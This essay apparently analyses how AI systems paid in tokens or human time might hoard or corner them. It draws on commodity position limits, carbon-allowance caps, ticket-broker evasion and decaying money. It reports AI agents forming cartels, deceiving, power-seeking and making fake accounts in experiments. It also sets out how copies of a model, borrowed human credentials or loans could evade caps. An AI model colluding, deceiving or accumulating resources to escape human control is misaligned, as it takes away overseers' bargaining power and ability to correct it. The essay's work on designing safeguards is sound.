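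Pressure to make money seems to encourage collusion. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), five buyers and five sellers, mostly using GPT-4.1, traded an unnamed metal for 30 rounds. They colluded sooner and more strongly when pressed to make more profit. Huang and colleagues tested three sellers of identical goods over ten rounds and told them to maximise their total profit. Prices rose or stayed high in one of five runs with plain instructions, in none of five with advice to value long-term returns, and in three of five with both that advice and a patient personality. These are too few runs to show whether patience matters. If it does, an AI patient enough to pay people in advance might also be patient enough to keep a cartel going.

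Cartels can break down when their members cheat. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reported that Opus 5 broke 11 truces with competitors, while GPT broke two and the Chinese model Kimi broke one. Collusion did not guarantee success either. Fable 5 finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the Arena, and the Japanese news site TechFeed reported that Opus 5 came second to GPT-5.6 Sol in a July round.

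The equivalent danger for human-only goods is collusion among buyers. If several AIs agreed not to outbid one another for reviewers, they could push fees down as a sole buyer would, even if each hired only a few. The clearest cases of collusion so far involve sellers.

Differences between models support the view that training matters. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 joined fewer cartels than earlier Claude models and showed none of their deceptive or power-seeking behaviour, but performed worse as a business. Some of that behaviour returned with Fable 5 less than two weeks later. The goal of making money therefore doesn't determine how an AI will pursue it, but an improvement in one model may not carry over to the next. Fable 5 sometimes justified its conduct by noting that its customers were simulated, so it might behave differently towards real people.

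### What the experiments leave unmeasured

None of these experiments shows an AI cornering rewards that only people can supply, because none gave an AI a reason to want them. They also provide little evidence of hoarding.

| Experiment | What the agents were after | Did they hold more than they needed? | Who gained control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, GPU | Profit, as instructed | No | Two agents together |
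| Chiu and colleagues, language models | Earnings | Not possible with jobs | Nobody |
| Zhang and Shang | Survival in most worlds | They competed for work even when energy was useless | The elected agent, in some worlds |
| Regmi and colleagues | Everyday life and business | They kept nearly all of a windfall | Nobody |
| Andon Labs, Fable 5 | Money, as instructed | Not reported | Cartels, in many runs |

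Even an experiment with real goods left little room for stockpiling. In 2025, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop and told it that the machine held about 10 products per slot and the inventory about 30 of each product. Anthropic also told Claude not to order far more than this.

Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, note that many experiments with competing agents involve only two-agent markets and fixed rules. They suggest studying whether agents acting for wealthy users would monopolise scarce goods such as appointment slots. A doctor's appointment is a claim on human time, so such a study would address human-only goods much more directly than one using GPU hours or chocolate bars.

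A direct test could give several AIs a use for ten signed human reviews a week and let them store reviews, resell them and book reviewers in advance. Researchers could then count how many reviews each AI held beyond its needs and see whether any booked reviewers to keep them from others. They could also offer each AI one more review in return for the same task, before and after it had built up a stock, to measure how much bargaining power the humans had lost. Running the test with and without an instruction to maximise profit would show whether the AIs accumulated reviews only because of that instruction.

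## Caps on holdings and how they are evaded

In Chiu and colleagues' simulated job market, no agent could do more than three jobs a round, which may be why none took over the market. An issuer could similarly cap how many reward tokens one AI may hold. American regulators have capped commodity traders' holdings since 1938, so there is a long record of what caps can do and how traders evade them.

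### How American position limits work

A position limit is a cap on how much of a good, or of contracts for it, one holder may own. The current US rule is the CFTC's *Position Limits for Derivatives* (2021), which covers futures on 25 commodities. Nine are farm products that had already had federal limits for decades. The other 16, including silver, had none until January 2022.

The most important limits apply in the spot month, when a contract is about to come due and a corner would take place. The CFTC set these limits at or below 25 per cent of deliverable supply, which the exchanges estimate and the CFTC checks. CFTC (2020), the draft that the commissioners approved, gives limits of 3,000 contracts for silver, 6,000 for gold and 50 for palladium. The silver limit is equal to 15 million ounces, which implies a deliverable supply of at least 60 million.

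Before the spot month, the usual formula for the nine farm products allows a speculator to hold up to 10 per cent of the first 50,000 open contracts plus 2.5 per cent of the rest. Corn's limit of 57,800 contracts corresponds to about 2.16 million open contracts. Metals have no federal limit before the spot month. The exchanges set either their own limit or an accountability level, above which a trader must explain its position if asked. The exchange can then order the trader to stop buying or to sell some of its contracts.

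Genuine hedgers are exempt from the limits. For example, a cutlery maker that has agreed to sell its goods at a fixed price next year can buy silver futures above the limit, because they protect it against a rise in the price of silver. Exchanges collect evidence about an applicant's physical business before they grant an exemption. They also have to consider whether the market could absorb an orderly sale of the whole position.

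A trader who exceeds a limit without an exemption has broken the rule, whatever the reason. *Little News is Good News* (2026), a presentation from the futures industry's trade association, FIA, stresses that intent is irrelevant. In September 2024 the CFTC fined a commodity dealer $1.5 million for exceeding a limit of 2,000 contracts and for lacking a system to warn its managers. A year later the exchange ICE fined a trading firm $20,000 for exceeding its limit within a single day, and took back its $6,729 profit.

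### Silver before and after 1980

Congress urged the CFTC to regulate silver futures effectively when it created the agency in 1974. But as Berkovitz recounts, the metal contracts that the CFTC approved the next year had no position limits. An advisory committee concluded in 1976 that limits were of little use and recommended closer surveillance instead. The CFTC's own economists disagreed in 1977, arguing that a large enough position can affect the price. Silver still had no limits when the Hunts began a large buying spree in 1979. The Chicago Board of Trade imposed a limit of 600 contracts that October, and Comex followed in January 1980.

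| Silver on Comex | Contracts close to delivery | All months together |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1980 | No limit | No limit |
| 1980 | 500 | 2,000 |
| 1984 | 1,500 | 6,000 |
| 1992 | 1,500 | Accountability level of 7,500, later 6,000 |
| Since 2022 | Federal limit of 3,000 | No federal limit |

At the start of 1980 the Hunts and their Bermuda company held about 19,400 silver futures contracts on more than one exchange. Counted as a single holder under the 1980 rule, they could have held only 2,000 on Comex. But position limits would not have applied to the metal they kept in vaults.

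### Preventing corners or punishing them

The case for limits draws heavily on a study of wheat prices in early 1925. The government's Grain Futures Administration blamed wide price swings on heavy trading by a few professionals, including five who each traded more than two million bushels. It found no concerted plan to manipulate the market. The first federal limit for grain, set in 1938, was two million bushels. A cap can therefore restrain a holder that means no harm, such as an AI that saves out of caution.

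After the silver crisis, the CFTC argued that limits also reduce the damage when a large holder has to sell, because a market can absorb only so much at once. It thought limits might have prevented the crisis.

Pirrong (1994), in *Squeezes, Corpses, and the Anti-Manipulation Provisions of the Commodity Exchange Act*, argued for heavy penalties after the event instead of prevention. He wrote that penalties work better if an offence is easy to detect afterwards, the offender can afford to pay and knows it is doing wrong, and trials cost little. He thought corners met all these conditions. Prices collapse and surplus goods flow out after a corner, which leaves clear evidence. Only wealthy traders can attempt one, and they don't do it by accident. If the penalties matched the harm, few would try, so there would be few trials to pay for.

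Regulators set limits in advance, but the risk of a corner changes with stocks and demand. Because a limit may stay the same for years, it will often be too strict and sometimes too loose. Pirrong also thought that limits stop speculators from taking on risks that others want to shed, and keep speculators' knowledge of supply and demand from affecting the price. The exemption for hedgers weakens limits further. By Pirrong's later account, large commercial traders, who can claim the exemption, carried out most of the major corners of recent decades.

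But penalties have a poor record, as Pirrong himself shows. The price of corn for July 1973 delivery rose 30 per cent on the last day of trading. Immediately afterwards, corn in the cash market cost 30 per cent less than the closing futures price. The CFTC still cleared the trader, because it considered only what the trader intended when it bought the contracts, not when it sold them at the high price. Up to 2017, the CFTC had won only one manipulation case in court, and that case did not involve a corner. Pirrong blames bad rulings and wants the law to define cornering more precisely.

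Limits are much easier to enforce, since a regulator only has to count contracts. But the fines that FIA lists show only that traders sometimes exceed limits and are punished, not that limits prevent corners.

The case for limits is stronger for an accumulating AI than for a silver trader. An AI that keeps what it buys never has to sell into a falling market, so there may be no price collapse to use as evidence. Humans can also punish an AI only while they still have power over it, and they may have little over one that has cornered a good in order to stop needing them.

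Pirrong's objection to fixed limits still applies. Suppose experts offer 1,000 hours of reviewing in a normal week, and an AI may buy at most 250. If half the experts are away in August, those 250 hours are half the supply. A limit on human time would have to change with the number of hours on offer.

Hedging exemptions would also be a problem, because they would go to the AIs with the most market power. An AI that needed expert reviews for medical research would have a good argument for exceeding the limit, but a buyer that will use up a good has more power over its price than one that will resell it. An issuer could reduce this risk by exempting only a fixed quantity for the duration of a documented project.

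### Who counts as one holder

A limit is easy to evade without an aggregation rule, which counts all holdings under common control as one. The CFTC's *Aggregation of Positions* (2016) requires traders to count an account with their own if they control the trading in it or own at least 10 per cent of it. People who have agreed, even tacitly, to act together count as one person. Anyone who holds or controls several accounts with "substantially identical trading strategies" must also add them together.

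A company can have its subsidiary's holdings counted separately from its own toward a cap if the two trade independently. Neither may know the other's trading decisions, nobody may control trading at both, and they must have separate offices and separately developed trading systems. According to a CFTC staff letter, a company can claim not to know what its subsidiary does, but not if it can in effect control the subsidiary or routinely sees relevant information.

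The 2016 rule requires companies to notify the CFTC when they claim this exemption, but since 2017 staff have waived the requirement unless the CFTC or an exchange asks for a notice. CFTC's *Agency Information Collection Activities Under OMB Review* (2026) confirms that traders do not currently submit these notices. The regulator therefore relies heavily on companies to apply the rule to themselves. Companies have reason to be careful, because a knowingly false statement in an application to an exchange is a felony.

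Traders can also stay within the limits by spreading a position across markets. The limit for natural gas contracts that settle in cash is 2,000, but it applies separately on each of three exchanges and again to private contracts called swaps. A trader can hold another 2,000 contracts for physical delivery, which makes 10,000 in all.

Other positions escape the limit because they differ slightly from the contract it covers. A swap counts toward the limit only if its material terms are identical to those of a covered contract. FIA believes this excludes a swap that pays cash based on the price of a future that requires delivery. A senior CFTC official informally disagreed in 2022, and the CFTC never acted on the industry's petition to settle the matter. A token issuer would leave a similar gap if it capped tokens but not promises of future tokens.

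### California's cap on emissions allowances

Emissions allowances are more like reward tokens than silver is, because a government creates them and decides how many there will be. A company in California's carbon market must hand in one allowance for each tonne of greenhouse gas it emits. CARB, the California Air Resources Board, limits how many a company can hold, and companies in the same corporate group share one limit:

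Holding limit = 0.1 × Base + 0.025 × (Annual budget − Base)

The base is 25 million allowances, so the formula has the same shape as the one for farm futures. ICAP, an international forum for governments with carbon markets, reports that California's budget was 334.2 million in 2020 and falls by about 13.4 million a year. The budget for 2026 is therefore about 254 million, which gives

0.1 × 25 million + 0.025 × 229 million ≈ 8.2 million

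Calculated from California's budget alone, the holding limit is 3.2 per cent of that budget, so it would take 31 separate groups to hold a full year's allowances. CARB uses the combined budget of California and its linked programmes, so the official limit is higher. Every extra 10 million allowances in the budget raise the limit by 250,000.

The percentage rises as the budget shrinks. It will be about 3.4 per cent for California's planned budget of 200.5 million in 2030, and would be 10 per cent for a budget of 25 million. An issuer that copied this formula would allow the most concentration in the smallest markets, where it takes the fewest tokens to corner the supply.

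Allowances also carry a year, called a vintage. One limit covers the current and all earlier vintages together, while each future vintage has its own. In 2018, a group had separate limits for allowances dated 2019, 2020 and 2021, so it could hold several times the basic limit in total, although it could not yet use the future-dated allowances. An issuer that sold tokens for future years would need to decide whether they count towards the same cap as current ones.

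California is still revising its rules on who belongs to a group, more than a decade after its market began operating. The CARB regulation requires companies to disclose their corporate associations and includes customer identity checks. In 2026, CARB staff proposed updating the test that groups companies when one person has a role in more than one of them, and adding a test for firms that run or advise commodity funds. AIs would be much harder to group than the market's current participants, which are registered companies with named representatives.

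### How ticket brokers get round purchase limits

Buyers can evade a cap when they can easily create new identities, as happens with concert tickets. Sellers often limit how many tickets each customer can buy, and in the United States the Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016 made it illegal to bypass the security measures that enforce these limits.

In August 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Key Investment Group, a ticket broker in Maryland. According to the FTC's complaint, the company and its affiliates bought at least 379,776 tickets from Ticketmaster in about 14 months for nearly $57 million, and resold some of them for about $64 million. They allegedly used thousands of accounts, many of them fictitious. They also allegedly used software to disguise their internet addresses, and devices to collect the security codes Ticketmaster sent by text message. The company had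 already sued the FTC, arguing that the Better Online Ticket Sales Act did not apply to its purchases.

The FTC alleged that a ticket broker used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to one Taylor Swift concert in Las Vegas, where the limit was six per customer. The accounts averaged 5.6 tickets each, so a seller that checked each account separately could have found no violation.

The business that enforces a cap may also profit when people evade it. In September 2025 the FTC sued Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation, alleging that Ticketmaster knowingly let brokers exceed its ticket limits because it earned fees when they bought tickets and again when they resold them on its site. According to the complaint, an internal review found that five brokers controlled 6,345 accounts and held 246,407 tickets. The companies dispute the claims. A marketplace that charged a fee on every token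 sale would have a similar reason to ignore false accounts.

### Fifty copies of one AI

If an issuer limits each AI to 2 per cent of all tokens but counts copies of the same AI as separate holders, fifty copies can together hold every token. Starting another copy takes only computing power. An AI may also be able to invent customers. In a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a model made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a software project.

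The issuer could count all copies of the same model as one holder. But if a thousand hospitals each used a copy, they would share the 2 per cent, or 0.002 per cent each. The issuer could instead count all copies working for one customer as one holder. This is fairer to the hospitals, but copies working for different customers could still act together. They might not need to communicate, because identical systems facing the same situation will often make the same choice. The CFTC's test for people who have agreed to act together could miss copies that act alike without an agreement. Its test for identical strategies is closer to what an issuer needs, though it applies only where one person holds or controls the accounts.

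As a compromise, the issuer could use both counts, allowing each customer 2 per cent and all copies of a model together 20 per cent. Ordinary customers would then have room to save, but a model whose copies were secretly cooperating could not take everything. The second limit would penalise customers of a popular model, because other customers might already have used up the model's 20 per cent.

Either way, the issuer has to know which model it is dealing with and whom the model works for. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed that each running instance of an AI have an identifier that others can use to look up information about it. This would make copies visible, but fifty copies would still have fifty identifiers, so the record for each would also have to list who controls it.

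*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to an aggregation rule. Its proposal would extend the login standards that websites already use so that an agent could prove who authorised it and what it was allowed to do. An issuer could then trace fifty agents to one person and count their tokens together, but would still need rules like California's to find the owner behind fifty companies. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked for comments on how organisations should identify and authorise the agents they use, so common standards may not arrive soon.

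Another approach is to require a different human for each account. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) described digital credentials that let people prove they are human without revealing who they are. If each person could get only one, an AI could not invent fifty customers. But it could pay fifty people to lend it theirs, which would cost $1,250 at RentAHuman's median price of $25 a task in February 2026. The privacy protections would also make it harder for two issuers to discover that the same person held the maximum with both.

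No identity system will catch every false account, so the penalty also matters. Suppose the issuer has a 5 per cent chance of detecting any given false account in a month. If an AI has fifty such accounts, the issuer has a 92 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of finding at least one that month. If the issuer can then trace the others and cancel all their tokens, the scheme will probably fail within weeks. If the issuer closes only the accounts it detects, the AI loses an average of 5 per cent of its tokens a month and can open new accounts to replace those it lost.

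### Caps on stock and caps on flow

Even if the issuer counts holders perfectly, a cap on how many tokens an AI holds does not limit how many it uses. Suppose 5,000 tokens exist, and each week AIs redeem 500 and the issuer sells 500 new ones. A 2 per cent cap allows an AI to hold 100. If every working day it redeems its 100 tokens and then buys 100 more, it gets all 500 of the week's new tokens, and the human work they pay for, without exceeding the cap.

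Caps on holdings work even less well for human time, because nobody can store it. An AI could hire every available reviewer every day and still hold nothing each evening. A cap on human time has to limit the share of hours an AI can buy in a day or a week, including hours reserved by contract.

A cap on purchases, by contrast, does not stop an AI from building up a stockpile over time. An AI that buys its limit of 20 tokens a month but uses only 10 will have 600 saved after five years. The silver rules have the same gap. A trader who took delivery on 3,000 contracts in each of four delivery months would acquire 60 million ounces without breaking the spot-month limit, because metal already in the vault does not count toward it.

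An issuer that wants to prevent both hoarding and heavy buying needs one cap on holdings and another on purchases. The first federal grain rules limited a trader to holding two million bushels in futures and to buying or selling the same amount in a day. The CFTC repealed the daily limits in 1979. California limits both how many emissions allowances a group can buy at auction and how many it can hold.

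Both caps could work as intended and still leave an AI with too much. Capping its share of the total supply makes sense if the aim is to protect other buyers, but it does not limit how long the AI could go without pay. If a million tokens exist, a 2 per cent cap allows an AI to hold 20,000, which would last more than 160 years at ten a month.

To keep its bargaining power, an issuer would have to base the cap on how long it would take to replace the AI. For the AI that schedules hospital operations, that means a cap below 60 tokens, or below 30 if the AI could halve its use during a dispute. The issuer would need to know the fewest tokens the AI could manage on, and the AI would have an incentive to overstate that number.

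## Expiry and decay of rewards

A cap on holdings works only if the issuer knows how few tokens an AI can manage on, but an expiry date doesn't require this knowledge. If every token becomes worthless six months after the issuer issues it, an AI's savings can't last longer than six months, however many tokens it has and however sparingly it uses them. Decay, a steady percentage loss in a holding, has a similar but looser effect. Economists call it demurrage when it applies to money.

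### What each rule does to a stockpile

Suppose an AI earns r tokens a month and each token expires after L months. It can hold only what it earned in the past L months, so its stock can't exceed rL. If it earns 110 tokens a month and they expire after six months, it can hold at most 660. If it uses 10 a month, 660 tokens would last five and a half years without expiry. With a six-month expiry, the last of them expires six months after the AI last earns any, however high its income was.

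Under decay, the AI loses a fraction d of its stock each month. If it uses c tokens a month, its stock S grows by r − c − dS, and the growth stops when decay cancels the monthly surplus:

S = (r − c)/d

At 10 per cent a month, an AI that earns 110 tokens and uses 10 settles at 100/0.1, or 1,000 tokens. If its income then stops, the stock shrinks by c + dS a month and runs out after

(1/d) ln(1 + dS/c)

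months. In this case that is 10 × ln 11, or 24 months, whereas 1,000 tokens that didn't decay would last 100 months.

For an AI that has reached its ceiling, the second formula simplifies to (1/d) ln(r/c). Doubling the AI's income to 220 would raise its stock to 2,100 but add only seven months. Halving its use during a dispute would add about six months, compared with 100 months if the tokens didn't decay.

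| Rule, for an AI that earns 110 and uses 10 | Largest stock | How long it lasts without pay |
|---|---|---|
| No expiry or decay | No limit | 100 months per 1,000 tokens |
| Decay of 1 per cent a month | 10,000 | 240 months |
| Decay of 10 per cent a month | 1,000 | 24 months |
| Decay of 40 per cent a month | 250 | 6 months |
| Expiry after 24 months | 2,640 | 24 months |
| Expiry after 6 months | 660 | 6 months |

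An issuer that wants savings to last no more than six months can set a six-month expiry. To get the same result from decay, the issuer needs to know how the AI's token income compares with its token use. But decay leaves the AI with 250 tokens instead of 660, which is safer if the AI can use them to pay other AIs.

Under either rule, 100 of the AI's 110 tokens disappear every month. An AI that foresees this has little reason to earn those 100, and may stop after ten tokens' worth of work. Humans would keep their bargaining power over that small amount of work, but to get more work they would have to offer something the AI can use more of.

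### Decaying tokens and impatient AIs

Another way to make the future count for less is to discount an AI's later rewards heavily, as Bostrom suggested. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to his book, lists this as an alternative to cryptographic rewards. An AI that cares little about later rewards would not find a long-term plan worth the immediate risk of detection by humans.

Discounting and decay have the same effect on an AI's decision whether to save. If an AI values a reward 10 per cent less for each month of delay, a token it will use in a year is worth 28 per cent of one it uses today. A perfectly patient AI would put the same value on saving a token that decays by 10 per cent a month, because only 28 per cent of the token would be left after a year.

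If an impatient AI saves a token and tokens don't decay, it still has the whole token a year later, while a patient AI whose token decays has 28 per cent of it left. Decay shrinks savings whatever the AI's motive, whereas discounting only weakens the motive to save. This matters because an AI may accumulate tokens without meaning to, as Regmi and colleagues' simulated townspeople did when they left a windfall unspent.

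Decay is also easier to adjust than an AI's patience. An issuer can publish a new decay rate, whereas developers would have to train the AI to be impatient and would find it hard to check that they had succeeded. And since decay doesn't make the AI care less about the future, a threat to stop its pay next year still matters to it. But a patient AI that can't protect itself by saving has more reason to try to control the issuer.

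### The onion corner of 1955

Traders can corner a good that spoils, though this seems hard because their stock loses value while they wait for the price to rise. In 1955 two onion traders, the New York grower Vincent Kosuga and the Chicago produce distributor Sam Siegel, gained control of almost all the deliverable supply in Chicago. In July 1956 Time reported the charges that the Commodity Exchange Authority, then the federal regulator, had brought against them.

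According to the charges, Kosuga and Siegel bought 928 carloads of onions that autumn and stored them in Chicago, which gave them 98 per cent of the stocks available for delivery on futures. They then asked 13 growers to buy onions from them and threatened to dump their stock on the market if the growers refused. The growers bought 285 carloads for $168,000, and in return the two men promised to keep the rest off the market until March.

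Kosuga and Siegel then allegedly began betting that the price would fall, and by February they had sold futures on 1,148 carloads. They shipped some of their ageing onions out of the city, had workers sort and repack them, and brought them back, which made it look as if new supplies were arriving. The price of a 50-pound bag fell from $2.75 in August to 10 cents by mid-March.

The U.S. Department of Agriculture's decision in *In re Vincent W. Kosuga, Sam S. Siegel, and National Produce Distributors* (1960) found too little evidence that Kosuga had tried to push up the price of November futures. It did find that the men had manipulated March prices downwards and had agreed to keep onions from delivery.

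The case therefore only partly supports the idea that perishable goods can be cornered. The traders gained control of the supply, and the onions kept long enough for them to use it. But they profited from a fall in price, and much of their power over the growers came from the threat to sell. Spoilage made this threat more believable, since everyone knew the onions had to be sold before spring. An AI with a large stock of expiring tokens could make a similar threat to other AIs that use the tokens as money.

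Limits on speculators in onion futures took effect in September 1956, according to the Commodity Exchange Authority's *Futures Trading in Onions*. Onion prices swung sharply again the following February, and in 1958 Congress banned onion futures. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange challenged the law, but Judge Huffman upheld it in *Chicago Mercantile Exchange v. Tieken* (1959). He cited a House committee's findings that futures trading had a pronounced short-term effect on onion prices, though perhaps none on the average price over a season. The committee had also found that few buyers used onion futures to protect themselves against price changes and that few growers could afford to.

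Huffman asked only whether Congress had a rational basis for the ban, so his ruling isn't evidence that the ban worked. He accepted that onion prices might never be fully stable because onions spoil and people buy roughly the same amount at any price. Economists later disagreed about whether prices became steadier. The ban did remove the short sellers that a classic squeeze needs, and a token issuer could do the same by refusing to recognise any sale of tokens or human hours for future delivery.

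### Electricity and the power to withhold

Onions last for months, but electricity was almost impossible to store in bulk when Pirrong (2000) studied it in *Manipulation of Power Markets*. A trader who takes delivery of electricity has to use it or resell it immediately at the same price. Pirrong concluded that a speculator with a large futures position but no power stations can't corner the market. A company that generates electricity can manipulate the price by producing less.

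Suppose the price is 100 − G dollars when a company generates G units, and each unit costs the company $20. If it has no futures, it does best by generating 40 units, at a price of $60. If it has already bought futures on another 40 units, it gains from a higher price on those as well. It then does best by generating only 20 units, which raises the price to $80 and earns it $400 more than generating 40 would.

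This power depends heavily on timing. When other companies have spare power stations, they replace the missing electricity at little extra cost, but even a small cut in output can cause a very large price rise when the whole system is close to capacity, because nobody can replace it. Pirrong showed this steep rise in a regional market in the eastern United States in the late 1990s.

Human attention is like electricity in that nobody can store it. Having reviewers under contract is equivalent to owning power stations. An AI with a third of the reviewers under contract may have little market power in a quiet month, but a great deal in a week when three companies need approval for new drugs. Expiry dates on tokens would not prevent this, because the AI isn't storing anything. It only needs to control the flow of reviews when other people need them.

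Human time may be easier to corner than electricity. In Pirrong's model, the trader's customers use a set amount of power, so the trader can't take extra to keep it from others, but an AI can book reviewers and leave them idle. Suppose a review normally costs $50 an hour, and the fee rises by $1 for each hour the AI takes off the market. The AI has bought promises of 150 hours at $50 an hour. It could demand 50 of those hours and waste them, which would raise the fee to $100. It could then let the sellers buy their way out of the other 100 hours at that price, collecting $10,000 for promises that cost it $7,500. This works only if people have promised hours that they then have to find.

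Pirrong preferred penalties to prevention for storable commodities, but the reverse for electricity, because electricity prices jump on hot days even without manipulation and a company that withholds power can blame a breakdown. He cites a generating unit whose owner asked $850 per megawatt-hour on 7 June 1999, although the unit had run at much lower prices on other days. The region was already short of power that day, so it was hard to tell how much difference the owner's price had made. An AI that kept reviewers idle could similarly claim that they were ill or busy.

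His remedy was to separate the companies that generate power from those that have to supply customers, and to limit the futures that generators may buy. Applied to human time, this would mean that an AI that needs many reviews could not also run the agency that supplies the reviewers.

### Stamped notes and spending vouchers

Governments have used expiring and decaying money to make people spend rather than hoard. In July 1932, during the Depression, the Austrian town of Wörgl began to pay for public works with its own notes. To keep a note at face value, its holder had to buy a stamp each month for 1 per cent of that value. People spent the notes quickly, often on overdue local taxes. Austria's central bank ended the experiment in 1933.

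Wörgl, famous among supporters of decaying money, is weak evidence for it. There was no similar town for comparison, and paying unemployed people to build roads would have helped Wörgl even with ordinary money. Its decay rate of 1 per cent a month would also do little to control an AI, since an AI spending ten tokens a month could still make a stock of 1,000 last 69 months.

A recent French experiment, reported in *Five Facts about MPCs* (Boehm, Fize and Jaravel, 2024), is much more informative. An MPC, or marginal propensity to consume, is the share of extra money that people spend. In May 2022, the researchers sent about 1,000 people €300 prepaid cards and used bank records to compare their total spending with that of about 90,000 households that received nothing. Some cards had no time limit, some expired after three weeks, and some lost about 10 per cent of their remaining balance each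 week.

| Type of card | Share of the €300 that became extra spending within a month |
|---|---|
| No time limit | 23 per cent |
| Loses about 10 per cent a week | 35 per cent |
| Expires after three weeks | 61 per cent |

Expiry had the larger effect, but it was the harsher rule, because anyone who did nothing lost everything after three weeks. A card losing 10 per cent a week would still have had about 73 per cent of its balance by then. At that rate, a stock of 1,000 tokens would last roughly eight months.

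It is surprising that the rules had any effect, because most households normally spend more than €300 in three weeks. They could have used up the card on their usual shopping and saved the same amount in the bank, without spending more than usual. Many instead paid for things by other means while they still had money on the card. Boehm and colleagues think the deadline drew people's attention to spending.

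An AI might plan more carefully, using expiring tokens for everything it was going to buy anyway and saving something that lasts. The French result depends on people failing to treat all their money as interchangeable, so the effect of expiry on an AI's total savings could be much smaller than the gap between 61 and 23 per cent suggests.

Several governments have issued time-limited vouchers or prepaid cards on a large scale to raise spending in a downturn, including Japan in 1999, Taiwan in 2009, and Hong Kong and Northern Ireland in 2021. None of these schemes tested whether expiry stops a determined saver from accumulating something else.

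### How Convex gathered votes that decay

Curve, a cryptocurrency exchange, is a better test of how large holders respond to decay. Holders of its token, CRV, can lock their tokens for up to four years in return for votes. Under Curve's published formula, the number of votes is the number of tokens multiplied by the years left on the lock, divided by four. Someone who locks 100 tokens for four years starts with 100 votes, has 50 after two years and has none when the tokens unlock.

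The votes are valuable because they decide which users receive newly created CRV. Lloyd, Ó Broin and Harrigan (2023), in *Emergent Outcomes of the veToken Model*, explain that the lock was meant to give power to people with a long-term interest in Curve, since locked tokens can't be sold.

A holder can escape the decay by extending the lock, which Curve allows at any time. A holder who does this every week keeps almost all of its votes indefinitely. Curve's rules permit this renewal, whereas repacking the onions only made them look fresh.

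Convex, a service built on top of Curve, does this for other people. Its users hand over their CRV, which Convex locks permanently, and receive a different token that they can sell at any time. Lloyd and colleagues found that Convex had 290 million CRV by March 2023, 45 per cent of all locked CRV. DEXTools' *What Is Convex Finance?* (2026) put Convex's share of the votes at roughly 49 per cent in May 2026, while Blockworks' *Yield Basis clears Curve DAO vote hurdle* described it as a majority.

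People who lock Convex's own token for 16 weeks or more vote on how Convex should use its votes on Curve, and Convex splits those votes in the same proportions. But according to Blockworks' *Token Transparency Convex Finance* (2026), three of five keyholders have to approve each result, so the users' vote is only advisory. One of the five runs Votium, a market where people pay for votes, and another represents Frax, the largest buyer there.

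Frax, which issues a digital currency, had directly locked only about 0.1 per cent of the CRV on Curve. It gained far more influence by holding Convex's token and paying voters about $104 million. Lloyd and colleagues estimated that a vote cost Frax 5.1 cents if it locked CRV itself, 2.2 cents through Convex and 1.5 cents through Votium. The comparison somewhat favours Votium, because Frax could get its locked tokens back but not its payments. Even so, a buyer paid less per vote by avoiding the four-year commitment.

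In Votium's fortnightly votes from early 2022 onward, each option's share of the payments offered had a correlation of 0.99 with its share of the votes. Lloyd and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the payments decided the votes, since some voters may have wanted the same outcome anyway.

Large holders have bargaining power on Curve. In December 2025 its voters rejected a grant worth about $6.2 million to Swiss Stake, the company that develops the exchange. According to The Defiant's *Curve DAO Rejects $6.2 Million Swiss Stake Funding Proposal*, addresses linked to Convex and a similar service, Yearn, cast nearly 90 per cent of the votes against. An amended grant passed later that month. In 2026 Swiss Stake made its next request "after discussing the proposal with the biggest voters".

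Curve designed its decay to reward commitment, not to prevent concentration, so this doesn't mean the rule failed at its purpose. But the rule's inconvenience helped Convex grow, because people wanted the benefits of a long lock without being stuck in one. A token issuer could cause the same problem if small AIs struggled to use their tokens before they expired, because a large AI could offer to manage everyone's tokens in return for control over how to spend them. To prevent this, the issuer would have to make sure that nobody can renew a token's lifetime and that holders can't hand over control of their tokens.

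### Promises and debts that do not expire

An AI whose tokens expire can lend them instead of saving them. Suppose the AI that earns 110 tokens a month and uses 10 lends the other 100 to AIs that are short of them. The borrowers spend the tokens before they expire and promise to repay the same number later. After ten months they owe the lender 1,000 tokens, and the debt doesn't decay. If humans then stop paying the lender, the borrowers can repay it ten fresh tokens a month from their own pay. This would meet its needs for 100 months, just as 1,000 saved tokens would if tokens never expired.

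The lender would accept much worse terms, because it would otherwise lose the tokens. If borrowers repaid only half, the lender could still go 50 months without pay. The loans would fail if humans stopped paying every AI at once, since nobody would have fresh tokens to repay with. But humans would have to give up the work of all the AIs to pressure one.

An issuer can block simple loans by tying each token to a named AI. A borrower could still repay by using its own tokens to buy a review the lender wanted. To stop this, the issuer would need to ask who each review was really for.

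Even an AI with no trading partners could exchange tokens that expire in six months for signed certificates, handmade objects or recorded judgements that last for decades. In the French experiment, Boehm and colleagues blocked cash withdrawals so that people couldn't turn the cards into ordinary money. An issuer would need a similar restriction, such as making tokens redeemable only for live conversation or for reviews that soon go out of date. Fewer AIs would want tokens with such narrow uses.

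### Deadlines and long projects

A shared expiry date could cause a rush. Suppose a hundred AIs each have 60 tokens that expire on 31 December, and each token buys an hour of a reviewer's time. If they all wait until December, they will ask for 6,000 hours in a month when reviewers can offer perhaps 1,000. Anyone who controls a large group of reviewers would then have a lot of bargaining power. Some AIs would also spend expiring tokens on reviews they hardly need, which would waste reviewers' scarce time.

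The issuer could avoid most of the rush by counting each token's lifetime from the day it awards the token, so that some tokens expire every day. Decay also avoids the rush, because a token loses a little value each day and there is no deadline for spending it.

Both rules make it harder to reward an AI with anything large. An AI that earns 20 tokens a month under a six-month expiry can never hold more than 120. If it wants a human study that costs 600, it can't save enough, so the study gives it no reason to work. Under 10 per cent decay it could save at most 200. The issuer could let it pay in instalments, but an instalment plan is a claim on future human work, and the AI might collect or resell such claims too.

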